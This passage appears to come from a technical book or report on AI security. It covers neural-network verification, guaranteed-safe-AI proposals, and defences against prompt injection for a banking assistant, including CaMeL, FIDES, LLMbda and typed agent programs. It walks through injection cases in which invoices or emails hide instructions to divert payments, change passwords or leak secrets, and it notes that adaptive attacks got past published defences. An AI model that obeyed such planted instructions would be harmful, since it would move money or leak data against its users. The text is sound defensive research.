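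Awareness has grown since then. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 64% of respondents said their organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. Having a process does not guarantee that anyone acts on the results. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* examined 600 organisations that had suffered breaches, and 13% of them reported a breach involving their AI models or applications. Of these, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI, a protection that Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended in 1975. IBM sells security products, however, and companies that suffer breaches are not typical.

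### When attacks become cheap

Anderson also explained why patching products after release favours attackers. Imagine a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who can test for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender with ten million hours will find about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the attacker's bug is almost certainly not among them. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which do not follow from the same assumptions but support the same conclusion.)

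Anderson saw two main solutions. Engineers can remove a whole class of bugs at once, as Rust has since done for many memory errors. Or they can make the security-critical part small enough to find every bug in it, as the designers of seL4 did. He doubted that vendors would keep that part small, because doing so would make application developers' work harder.

AI is now making attackers' work much cheaper. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). A typical attempt with the newer model cost less than $200, though nobody was actively defending the network.

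In Anderson's example, suppose AI multiplies the attacker's testing time by 1,000 and the defender's stays the same. The attacker then finds about 1,000 bugs a year, and the defender knows about ten of them. If the defender's time also grows a thousandfold, the defender finds all but about 45 of the million bugs within a year, and the attacker has probably found none of those 45. But on the first day the attacker finds two or three bugs, and the defender has probably found none of them.

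Real bugs vary in how hard they are to find, and repairs take time and can introduce new bugs. But the example shows that a vendor who does this testing before release can fix most of the bugs before attackers have a product to search.

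## Proving properties of neural networks and of AI behaviour

The proofs of seL4 and CompCert concern code that people wrote to do particular things. Nobody writes a neural network's behaviour line by line, so researchers have looked for properties that mention only the network's inputs and outputs. The most studied property is that a small change to an input does not change the answer. Tools can now prove this for some inputs to networks with more than 100 million weights, but the property rules out few of the attacks that a bank's assistant faces. A more ambitious proposal is to prove statements about what an AI system will do to the world.

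### Local robustness

Suppose the bank uses a small network to read the digits on scanned invoices. The network receives 784 numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel in a 28-by-28 image on a scale from 0 to 1. It outputs a score for each of the ten digits, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. Given an adversarial example, the network might answer 7 where the customer still sees a 1.

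Local robustness rules this out near a particular image. If x₀ is the image and ε is a small number, the specification is:

> For every image x, if no pixel of x differs from the corresponding pixel of x₀ by more than ε, the network gives x the same answer as x₀.

Researchers call the set of images that meet this condition a ball around x₀. They often write ε as a fraction of 255, because image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. Even at ε = 1/255, each pixel can go up, go down or stay the same, which allows up to 3^784 images (about 10^374), too many to test one by one.

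A single run can violate local robustness because the answer for x₀ is fixed. Global robustness requires every pair of nearby inputs to get the same answer, so it is a hyperproperty like R1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) is one recent attempt to prove it. No useful network can have global robustness without exceptions, because a network that gives more than one answer must switch between answers somewhere, and inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

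A robust answer can be wrong. For example, a network that classifies every image as a 7 is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a tool has proved robustness.

### A network with two neurons

To prove local robustness, a tool subtracts another digit's score from the correct digit's score and tries to show that the difference is positive throughout the ball. It repeats this for each of the other digits. A point in the ball where any difference is zero or negative is a counterexample.

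Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a network with one input x, which can vary between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons. The output y is the difference between the two scores:

> y = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) + 0.5

The quickest method is to track the range of each term separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the first term lies between 0 and 2. The second term, ReLU(2x), also lies between 0 and 2. The lower bound on y takes 0 for the first term and 2 for the second, which gives −1.5. The upper bound takes 2 for the first and 0 for the second, which gives 2.5. This range includes negative numbers, so the interval bounds do not prove the property.

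In fact y is always 0.5. When x is positive, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(2x) is 2x, so y = 2x − 2x + 0.5. When x is negative, both ReLUs are zero. The interval method fails because it allows one term to be 0 while the other is 2, which is impossible when both depend on the same x.

The proof has to split the problem at x = 0 and also keep the linear expressions, so that one 2x cancels the other. With the split alone, the interval method still gives each term a range from 0 to 2 for x between 0 and 1.

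### Why exact answers are hard

Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, automates this kind of reasoning. It first looks for a solution to the network's linear equations, ignoring the ReLUs. If a candidate solution violates a ReLU, Reluplex tries to repair the solution, and it splits the problem into two cases only if repeated repairs fail. In the example, it would look for an x that makes y zero or less and find none, because y = 0.5 in both cases.

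Reluplex's main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

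The example needs only two cases because both neurons switch at zero. In general, each neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could give 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that the exact problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every instance, and finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems.

One of the competition's benchmarks shows the connection by turning a standard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a neural network. The puzzle is to find true or false values for variables that satisfy every condition in a list, such as "a or b or not c". The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, and has a neuron for each condition. For the example above, the neuron computes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the condition is broken (c is true and both a and b are false) and 0 otherwise. The outputs of these neurons add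 up to zero only if the puzzle is solved. Other neurons detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1. A tool that can always determine whether some input gives a total of zero can therefore solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

However, NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The benchmark contained 100 such puzzles with up to 100 variables, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them.

### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

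Most tools now avoid splitting for as long as they can. They look for straight lines that enclose each ReLU. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) always lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, and ReLU(2x) lies between x and x + 1. Substituting these lines into the example gives a lower bound on y:

> y ≥ 2·(x/2) − (x + 1) + 0.5 = −0.5

The same calculation gives an upper bound of 1.5. The x's cancel, so the range is half as wide as the interval method's, but it still includes negative numbers.

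Passing such lines through the network layer by layer is called bound propagation, and CROWN is a widely used version. Other tools use zonotopes, symmetrical shapes that also record how quantities depend on each other. In the example, zonotopes give the same range, −0.5 to 1.5. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) gives an example of a property that can be proved with two zonotopes, one for each case of a ReLU, but not with intervals or a single zonotope.

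The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with splitting. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 never exceeds ReLU(x), so the tool can choose the slope. In the example, a slope of 0 gives a lower bound of −1.5 for y, and a slope of 1/2 gives −0.5. The "α" refers to the search for the slopes that give the best bounds. If these bounds do not show whether the property holds, the tool splits a neuron into its two cases and calculates new bounds for each. The "β" refers to the method for including the condition that defines each case, such as x ≥ 0, in the new calculation.

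This procedure, called branch-and-bound, discards every case whose lower bound is positive and splits the others again. It stops when no cases remain, when it finds a counterexample or when it runs out of time. It saves work because one good bound can eliminate a very large number of cases at once.

Some tools split the range of inputs instead of the neurons. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes RefineZono, which proved a difficult ACAS Xu property by first dividing the input space into 6,300 regions. RefineZono's experiment on handwritten digits used a network with only 150 neurons.

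### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. In 2025, the main track had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, it had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The tool's team had won four years in a row by 2024 (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*).

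Vibecheck came second. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers marked none of its answers as wrong. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers.

The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. That is a small number of properties, and a network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. On a benchmark designed to be hard, which used much smaller image classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of 60 problems.

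The networks in that benchmark had been specially trained to make proofs easier. Ladner and colleagues report the networks' accuracy on 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Test images | Largest change per pixel (ε) | Correct | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
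| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary classifiers label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so obtaining the proofs means giving up a lot of accuracy. If the bank's digit reader lost accuracy on this scale, misreadings of unaltered digits would probably do more harm than attacks that alter pixels.

The verification tools also belong to the trusted computing base. NeuralSAT came fourth in the competition, but 94 of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN had one such answer. The organisers do not check proofs of robustness directly but count one as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed if the counterexample is hard to find. One benchmark contains hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

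Another gap comes from rounding. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the numbers in a network at every step. The running program can therefore give a different answer from the proved one when an input is very close to the border between two answers. The overflow in the daily-limit example had a similar cause.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the inside of the network. To read a digit, the bank would make many copies of the image, add random noise to every pixel of each copy, run the network on all of them and take the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

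Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this combined classifier keeps its answer for every change smaller than R, where

> R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB is the probability that it gets the second most common answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

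This R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On the 784-pixel image, an attacker could change one pixel by almost 0.64, or every pixel by almost 0.023, without changing the answer.

The formula is easiest to understand when the border between two answers is flat. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the image's side, the border must be 1.28 standard deviations away, which is 0.64 when the standard deviation is 0.5. Until the image moves that far, most copies stay on the original side. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of border would let a smaller move change the majority answer.

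The method works with networks of any size because it only has to run them. But the bank must estimate pA from a sample, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence. Suppose there are two possible answers, σ is 0.5 and the network gives the same answer for all 1,000 copies. At 99.9% confidence, the bank can conclude that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23. With 100,000 copies and the same result, the radius is still only about 1.9. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it also makes digits harder to read.

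### How far this is from a language model

The bank's assistant uses a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Transformers are harder to verify than simple ReLU networks because they multiply uncertain quantities, which makes the bounds looser. The competition included two tiny image-classifying transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, and the proposers removed problems that were easy to solve or had known counterexamples. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but a tool that wrongly declared everything robust would probably have got the same score, because the problems with known counterexamples had been removed. ACT gave ten faulty answers on other benchmarks.

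Researchers have worked for several years on verifying networks that process text. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes DeepT, which verifies that replacing words with synonyms does not change a transformer's answer. safeNLP, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, deals with chatbots. One of its two networks detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. For each test sentence, the benchmark's proposers generated paraphrases and found the smallest box containing their lists. The tools then had to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

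They proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may be a list that no real sentence produces, and a paraphrase that nobody thought of may lie outside the box. The proofs also cover only the small classifier and take the language model's output as given.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues applied verification to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They believe nobody had previously verified a language model of this size from input to output. They also tested two components of GPT-2 that earlier researchers had found to attend to repeated names. They proved that one kept its focus under small changes in all 60 test sentences, while the other did so in only one.

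A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the balls in this research surround those numbers. Their radius was only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the balls contain no other text and the result does not cover an attacker who replaces even one word. The input-to-output results are weaker than a complete proof because they rely partly on sampling with a safety margin. The method took about 45 minutes per sample on a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters.

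*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for language models with billions of parameters. Current models can have hundreds of billions. The paper also points out that nobody has a satisfactory mathematical description of which texts mean the same thing, and that more computing power will not solve this problem. Without such a description, the bank cannot write the specification it wants a tool to check.

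### Attackers outside the ball

A small ball suits threats such as slight random errors from cameras and sensors, or an attacker's change that must be small enough for a customer to overlook. But the sender of an invoice controls the whole document, so someone trying to mislead the bank's assistant can write a new paragraph, and R1 has to hold for every paragraph they might write. The stickers that make image classifiers misread road signs are also outside the usual ball, because they change a few pixels by a large amount.

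Even for images, a small numerical change is a poor substitute for what people would call a small change. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) doubted whether the methods would extend to rotated images or malware detection. The 2026 competition included a malware classifier and images from a moving camera. The tools proved 93 of 100 properties for the camera, but its movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, much smaller than those of a phone held in the hand.

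Local robustness also concerns one input at a time. Proofs for yesterday's invoices do not cover an invoice that arrives tomorrow, so the bank would have to run the verifier on every new document or rely on its average result for past documents.

Other properties may be more useful. If a network gives each transfer a fraud score, the bank could require that increasing the amount, with everything else the same, never lowers the score. This property, called monotonicity, covers large changes as well as small ones, and people who know nothing about neural networks can understand it. It compares two runs of the network, which the competition's old specification language could not express directly. The new version can, and the 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity problems based on ACAS Xu. Tools found counterexamples in all 50, so the networks did not have the property. A bank would find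 such a result valuable before launch.

### Proofs about effects in the world

None of these properties mentions money leaving an account. In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that powerful AI systems should have to come with proofs that they meet safety specifications. Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI. It summarised the idea for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which had asked for comments on security by design. The Future of Life Institute's *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* (2024) lists five components:

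- provably compliant systems, which meet a formal specification
- proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that running it will meet the specification
- provably compliant hardware, which can run only such code
- provable contracts, which check that a physical action follows the rules before a device carries it out
- provable meta-contracts, which govern how people may create or change the other contracts

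A provable contract for the bank would resemble R3. Secure hardware would hold the payment credentials and block any transfer without a matching authorisation. A meta-contract might require two directors to approve any change to that rule. Both the contract and the meta-contract seem achievable, because they refer to events a computer can record.

The submission goes much further, suggesting that the highest meta-contract might contain basic human values and that hardware could make violations physically impossible. Nobody has written a specification of human values that a program could check. The hardware claim depends on a model of the hardware, which may leave out attacks such as Spectre.

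The Future of Life Institute's submission describes how the parts would fit together but does not report that anyone has built and attacked such a system. The Institute therefore overstates the research when it calls it a proof of concept that developers can secure AI systems by design. A proof about a language model would have to cover the behaviour its weights produce as well as its code, because the code performs much the same arithmetic whatever the weights are. Current tools can prove such behaviour only for small networks and small changes to the input.

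*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a more general framework with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for instance that the chance of an unacceptable effect in a year is below one in a million.

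For the bank, the world model would describe the payment network, the customers and what fraudsters can send. The specification might limit the expected number of transfers that customers did not intend. The verifier would have to show that the assistant and the software around it together stay within that limit.

### Who proves the world model?

Critics object that no one can prove that the world model itself is accurate. A proof can only establish what follows from the model, so people have to check by observation whether the model fits the world. Suppose that 1,000 forged invoices reach customers each month, and the bank's model assumes that customers approve one in 1,000 of them. The verifier correctly proves that the bank should expect one fraudulent payment a month. If tired customers actually approve one in 20, there will be 50, even though the proof contains no error. Attackers have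 a strong incentive to look for such wrong assumptions.

The proponents accept that their guarantees depend on the world model. Like the defenders of software verification, they prefer written assumptions to unstated ones, and they add that engineers already rely on models when they certify bridges and aircraft. People can compare an explicit model with data and correct it. The model can allow for uncertainty by including a range of possibilities instead of a single prediction. While the system runs, a monitor can compare events with the model and switch the system to a simpler, safer mode if the two diverge.

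The reply works best when a cautious model still lets the verifier prove something useful. R3 makes no assumption about what an invoice contains, so no invoice can make that part of the model wrong. The same approach fails for customers' judgement. If the bank allows for the possibility that customers approve every forged invoice, their approvals cannot make its model wrong, but the verifier can no longer prove that losses will be low. A monitor may also detect a mismatch between the model and reality only after some of the money has gone. The framework therefore seems better suited to a payment system or a computer chip than to an assistant that gives open-ended advice to people.

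### ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, has been funding work on this framework under the name Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published the original plan in early 2024. His successor, Nora Ammann, writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that the aim was to show that the most advanced AI could bring economic benefits in fields where failures are dangerous. One part of the programme would build mathematical tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. In ARIA's original design, AI assistants would help people write and review the models and specifications, and people would check sample predictions for mistakes. This partly answers the critics, because it requires people to keep checking the world model.

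Another part, Technical Area 2, was to develop the machine learning that the tools needed. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a call for a single team to lead the area's second phase with a budget of £18 million. ARIA (2025) cancelled that phase in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. After seeing several generations of commercial models improve, the programme's leaders expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's funding. They also thought it more likely than not that they would have selected no team.

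ARIA put more effort into the mathematical tools instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a move towards practical applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. The agency's chief executive is now Kathleen Fisher, who co-wrote the account of the HACMS helicopter and quadcopter tests. ARIA reviews proposals every quarter under an open call and expects to fund a small number of projects. Starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics avoids some of the difficulty with world models, because engineers design software and chips to follow written specifications, which don't exist for the behaviour of a bank's customers.

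## Securing AI agents by restricting what untrusted data can influence

A bank can prove limits on what an invoice can affect, even though it cannot yet prove how its language model will respond to the invoice. Designers who take this approach assume that an attacker will sometimes manipulate the model, so they build the conventional software around it to block actions the bank has prohibited, even when the model has been manipulated. This follows David C's advice to treat the model as a confused deputy. Since 2023, several research groups have turned the idea into working systems and machine-checked proofs.

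### Why filters and training give no guarantee

Instead of restricting what untrusted data can influence, developers can make the model harder to fool. A filter inspects incoming text for signs of an attack, and extra training teaches the model to ignore instructions in documents. Both reduce the number of successful attacks, but an attacker can keep rewording the text until something works. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites experiments by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks adapted to each defence got past twelve recent defences. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found almost no successful attacks.

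Dongol also gives a formal reason to expect this. In a defence called spotlighting, software marks untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. For every way of marking text, there is a possible model that ignores the marks and follows the instructions anyway, so a proof that covers every possible model cannot show that spotlighting works. A designer could assume that the model respects the marks, but the bank doubts that assumption. Marking may still be useful as an extra layer, since real models often respect it.

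### Two models with different powers

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern, which splits the assistant's work between two models. A privileged model reads the customer's request, plans the work and calls tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools and can only return values. Conventional software passes those values to the steps of the plan that use them, without showing them to the privileged model.

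Suppose a customer asks which of last month's payments were refunds. The quarantined model reads the payment descriptions, one of which contains an instruction to transfer money to a stranger. The model may well try to follow the instruction, but it has no transfer tool, and the privileged model never receives the instruction.

The pattern does not protect the values themselves. If the bank asks the quarantined model for the account number on an invoice, hidden text in the invoice can make the model return the attacker's number. Dongol describes a similar problem with secrets, where a quarantined model that can also see the user's private notes may copy them into an answer that the plan then sends out.

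### Paying an invoice with CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and a new group of colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds tracking of where each value came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program, and a special interpreter runs it. If the customer types "pay the attached invoice", the program might be:

```
invoice := read_file("invoice")
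payee   := ask_quarantined("Which account should be paid?", invoice)
amount  := ask_quarantined("What is the total?", invoice)
send_money(payee, amount)
```

The privileged model writes all four lines before the system opens the invoice. The interpreter then runs the first line and tags the invoice's text as untrusted. In the next two lines, the quarantined model reads the invoice and returns an account number and an amount, which inherit the tag. The bank can require a fixed format for these answers, such as a number with two decimal places, so they cannot contain an instruction.

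Before running the last line, the interpreter checks the tags against the bank's policy for the transfer tool. If the policy requires a trusted payee, the interpreter refuses the payment. It does this even when the invoice is genuine, because the tag records only where the account number came from. The bank can avoid this by showing the customer the exact values and endorsing them once the customer approves, as R1 provides. If the customer had typed "pay the plumber €80" instead, the program could have taken the account number from the saved payees, and the payment would have gone through without asking the customer to approve it.

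If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to change the customer's password, the assistant does not carry it out, because no line of the program changes passwords and the quarantined model cannot add one.

Microsoft's FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), also separates the two models. It labels messages and tool results by trust and secrecy, and allows a tool call only if the decision to make it rests on trusted input. In the invoice example, it would also refuse the transfer, after checking the labels on the data behind it. FIDES uses the same control loop for every task, while CaMeL's model writes a new program for each one. The fixed loop made it easier to prove a noninterference theorem for FIDES, and CaMeL has no comparable theorem.

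### Gaps in the tracking

Garby and colleagues examined both systems and found that tracking tends to fail at the boundaries of what it covers. For example, CaMeL does not track implicit flows through skipped branches, as described earlier. Its stricter mode also tags values with the conditions that control them.

A second gap in CaMeL is the retry loop outside the interpreter. When a program fails, this loop has the model write a new one, but the loop itself is ordinary Python code without tags. Whether the policy blocked a run can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about it. Leaking one answer is usually tolerable, but the loop allows repeated attempts, and 14 answers are enough to identify a four-digit code. CaMeL censors error messages to limit the problem, but without any formal guarantee.

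FIDES deliberately leaves some gaps. It does not track secrets through a program's branches, and it has an option to accept untrusted values from a small set, such as yes or no, because they carry so little information. Its designers left that option off in their own tests. A yes or no from a stranger's document could still decide whether a payment happens, so the bank would have to review each use of the option. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer who sees such a value pass cannot tell an intended exception from a leak.

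### LLMbda: labels on values and conversations

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to close these gaps. It labels each value and each conversation as a whole. With these labels alone, a conversation that included an invoice could never again produce a trusted payment.

Two commands prevent this. "Fork" copies the current conversation, lets the program work in the copy, then discards the copy and returns to the original. "Clear" empties the conversation. Together they produce a quarantined model in one line:

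```
quarantine(question) = fork (clear; ask(question))
```

The answer keeps its untrusted label, but the main conversation stays free of untrusted data. A programmer can then write the dual-model pattern when needed, instead of having it built into the system. "Fork" is also useful on its own. The bank could explain once how to find the total on an invoice, then fork that conversation for each of three invoices, so that text in one cannot affect how the model reads the others.

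If the model replies with code, LLMbda runs it under the label of the conversation that produced it. Code that a model writes after reading an untrusted invoice can therefore produce only untrusted results. LLMbda also stops a program that tries to add to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret, because the absence of a message when the branch is skipped could reveal something about the secret.

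The command "endorse" removes the untrusted mark from a value. It works only where the program's own control flow is trusted, so an attacker gains nothing by getting the model to write "endorse" into code derived from an invoice. An attacker can get around this protection only if the bank has already endorsed the attacker's text, because code written from that text counts as trusted and its endorsements work. Garby and colleagues describe a stricter version that marks endorsed values and refuses to endorse anything derived from them.

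### What the theorem covers

The main theorem is that every LLMbda program, including code that a model writes during the run, satisfies the probabilistic definition of noninterference described earlier. Untrusted inputs can affect a trusted result only by making runs fail, and the same holds for secret inputs and public results. The theorem holds however the model behaves.

The proof compares real runs of a program with imaginary ones, as seen by an observer who can see only trusted values. An imaginary run skips every computation as soon as its label becomes untrusted and puts an empty value in its place. If two real runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, their imaginary versions give exactly the same results, because everything that differs has been skipped. Skipping can only make a run more likely to finish, so each visible result is at least as probable in the imaginary run as in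 either real run. Its probability in the imaginary run is therefore the common upper limit that the definition requires.

In a second theorem, Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing untrusted data cannot weaken confidentiality, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. Endorsement does give up some integrity, so for the bank, a careless endorsement could break R1 but would not by itself break R2.

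Both theorems are "termination-insensitive", which means that they don't cover what an attacker can do or learn from whether a run finishes. If a run fails only when the customer is overdrawn, anyone who notices the failure learns about the overdraft. CaMeL's retry loop can repeat this leak, but LLMbda's cannot, because it is inside the labelled language. If a bank's own app restarted failed runs, the leak could be repeated again, and the theorem would not cover it. The theorems also compare only final results, so they do not cover how long a run takes.

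The interpreter that runs LLMbda programs and calls the model is written in Lean, so the theorems are about the program that runs, unlike Amazon's proofs about Cedar. The Lean proofs treat the language model as an unknown function from conversations to replies. The trusted computing base still includes the network code that contacts the model, Lean itself, and the labels and checks that programmers put on each tool.

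### A test on simulated banking

Garby and colleagues tested Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and 9 attacks. They ran every pairing of task and attack three times with each of three language models, which gave 1,296 attacked runs.

A model's first program often fails, and the error message may contain untrusted text. If the model reads that message, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted. Randori therefore lets the model test its programs on fake data, where the transfer tool does nothing and every file has the same placeholder text. Once a program works, the model writes the final version, which may include endorsements, still without having seen any real data.

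The table shows how many of 48 runs without attacks completed the task, and how many attacks succeeded. GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5 are the language models.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 | 36 | 31 | 2 of 1,296 |
| Randori without endorsement | not tested | 30 | 26 | 0 of 864 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 32 | not tested | 34 | 5 of 622 |
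| CaMeL with policy checks | 18 | not tested | 18 | 0 of 588 |

Turning on the policy checks roughly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. Randori, whose checks were always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. This result is promising, but some of Randori's advantage comes from looser rules, because it enforces only part of CaMeL's policies and its model can write endorsements that get a value past a check. The margins of error are also wide, at about 19 percentage points either way for Randori with GPT-5.2, because there were only 16 tasks.

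The attack figures are weaker evidence of security than they appear. Garby and colleagues point out that in 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that a program for the task would never call. Planning before reading untrusted data stops nearly all of these attacks, which is why CaMeL did so well even without checks. AgentDojo also uses known attacks, and a determined attacker would adapt. The argument that LLMbda can resist new attacks therefore depends on its theorems. The test mainly shows that an agent can do useful work under LLMbda's restrictions.

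### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Noninterference rejects some agents that work as intended, such as an assistant that has to reveal calendar information to strangers when it replies to their meeting requests. Dongol therefore proposes relative security, which compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same restrictions, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is secure if, whenever an attacker can use it to tell two secrets apart, some input to the reference agent would also tell them apart.

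Suppose an email tricks the meeting assistant into sending the calendar. Relative security permits this, since the sender could have got the calendar with a genuine request. If the email tricks the assistant into adding a password reset code, the assistant violates relative security, because no email would make the reference agent reveal the code.

Relative security can accept an injection that reveals a whole secret at once, even when the reference agent only lets a stranger guess the secret and answers "right" or "wrong". This is because, for any two secrets, some guess would get a different answer for each. Dongol also defines a stricter, "uniform" version that rejects such an injection.

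The central result is that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the software revokes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores those tools. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, and that the times when the model follows an injection do not depend on secrets or on the software's responses. The tools must be revoked immediately because an agent that reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses its tool for sending messages can leak the secret before the tool is revoked.

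If a bank's assistant lost the transfer tool whenever it opened an invoice, it could never pay one, so it needs approvals. Dongol shows that approving a tool, rather than an exact call, is unsafe. If a customer approves "one transfer", an injection can use up the approval first, and the software then refuses the customer's own transfer. Approving the exact call works much better. Provided the model does not keep obeying injections forever, every approved message is eventually sent and no other message is. This guarantee is almost what the bank wants from R3. Exact approval can still leak information through timing, because an injected copy of the approved message is sent slightly early only when a secret matches that message.

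Dongol reached verdicts on 25 small example agents, using about 31,600 lines of Isabelle. Claude Code helped write the proofs, and Isabelle checked them. The framework covers only leaks, so it does not address an injection that diverts a payment without revealing anything. It therefore supports R2 more directly than R1.

### Typed programs

The bank could also apply a type system to the programs the model writes. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, have the model write its programs in Haskell, a language whose types show which outside effects a program can have. Their system, ELBA, runs a program only if it fits a type that the developer chose.

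One example is a calculator on a public website. A visitor asks it to delete all the files on the server and then compute a factorial. The model may write a program that does both, but the developer has specified that the result must be a plain integer. A Haskell program of that type cannot touch files, so ELBA rejects the model's program. A bank could enforce its separate type for approved account numbers in the same way.

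Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets the model look at results and then write another program, which must obey the same restrictions or tighter ones. This is more flexible, but it gives up the protection of planning before reading, so security depends entirely on the types. The guarantee also requires the surrounding software, including any retry loop, to be written in the same language.

ELBA, which Garby and colleagues call TypeGuard, reused an existing Haskell library for information-flow control. They report that turning on its policies reduced the number of workplace-chat tasks it completed from 15 of 21 to 8, compared with 7 for CaMeL under the same conditions. The types blocked all 105 attacks in that test.

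### When the facts are uncertain

Using labels such as "secret" assumes that the bank knows what a document contains, but often it has only a classifier's estimate. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the probability that an action breaks a policy.

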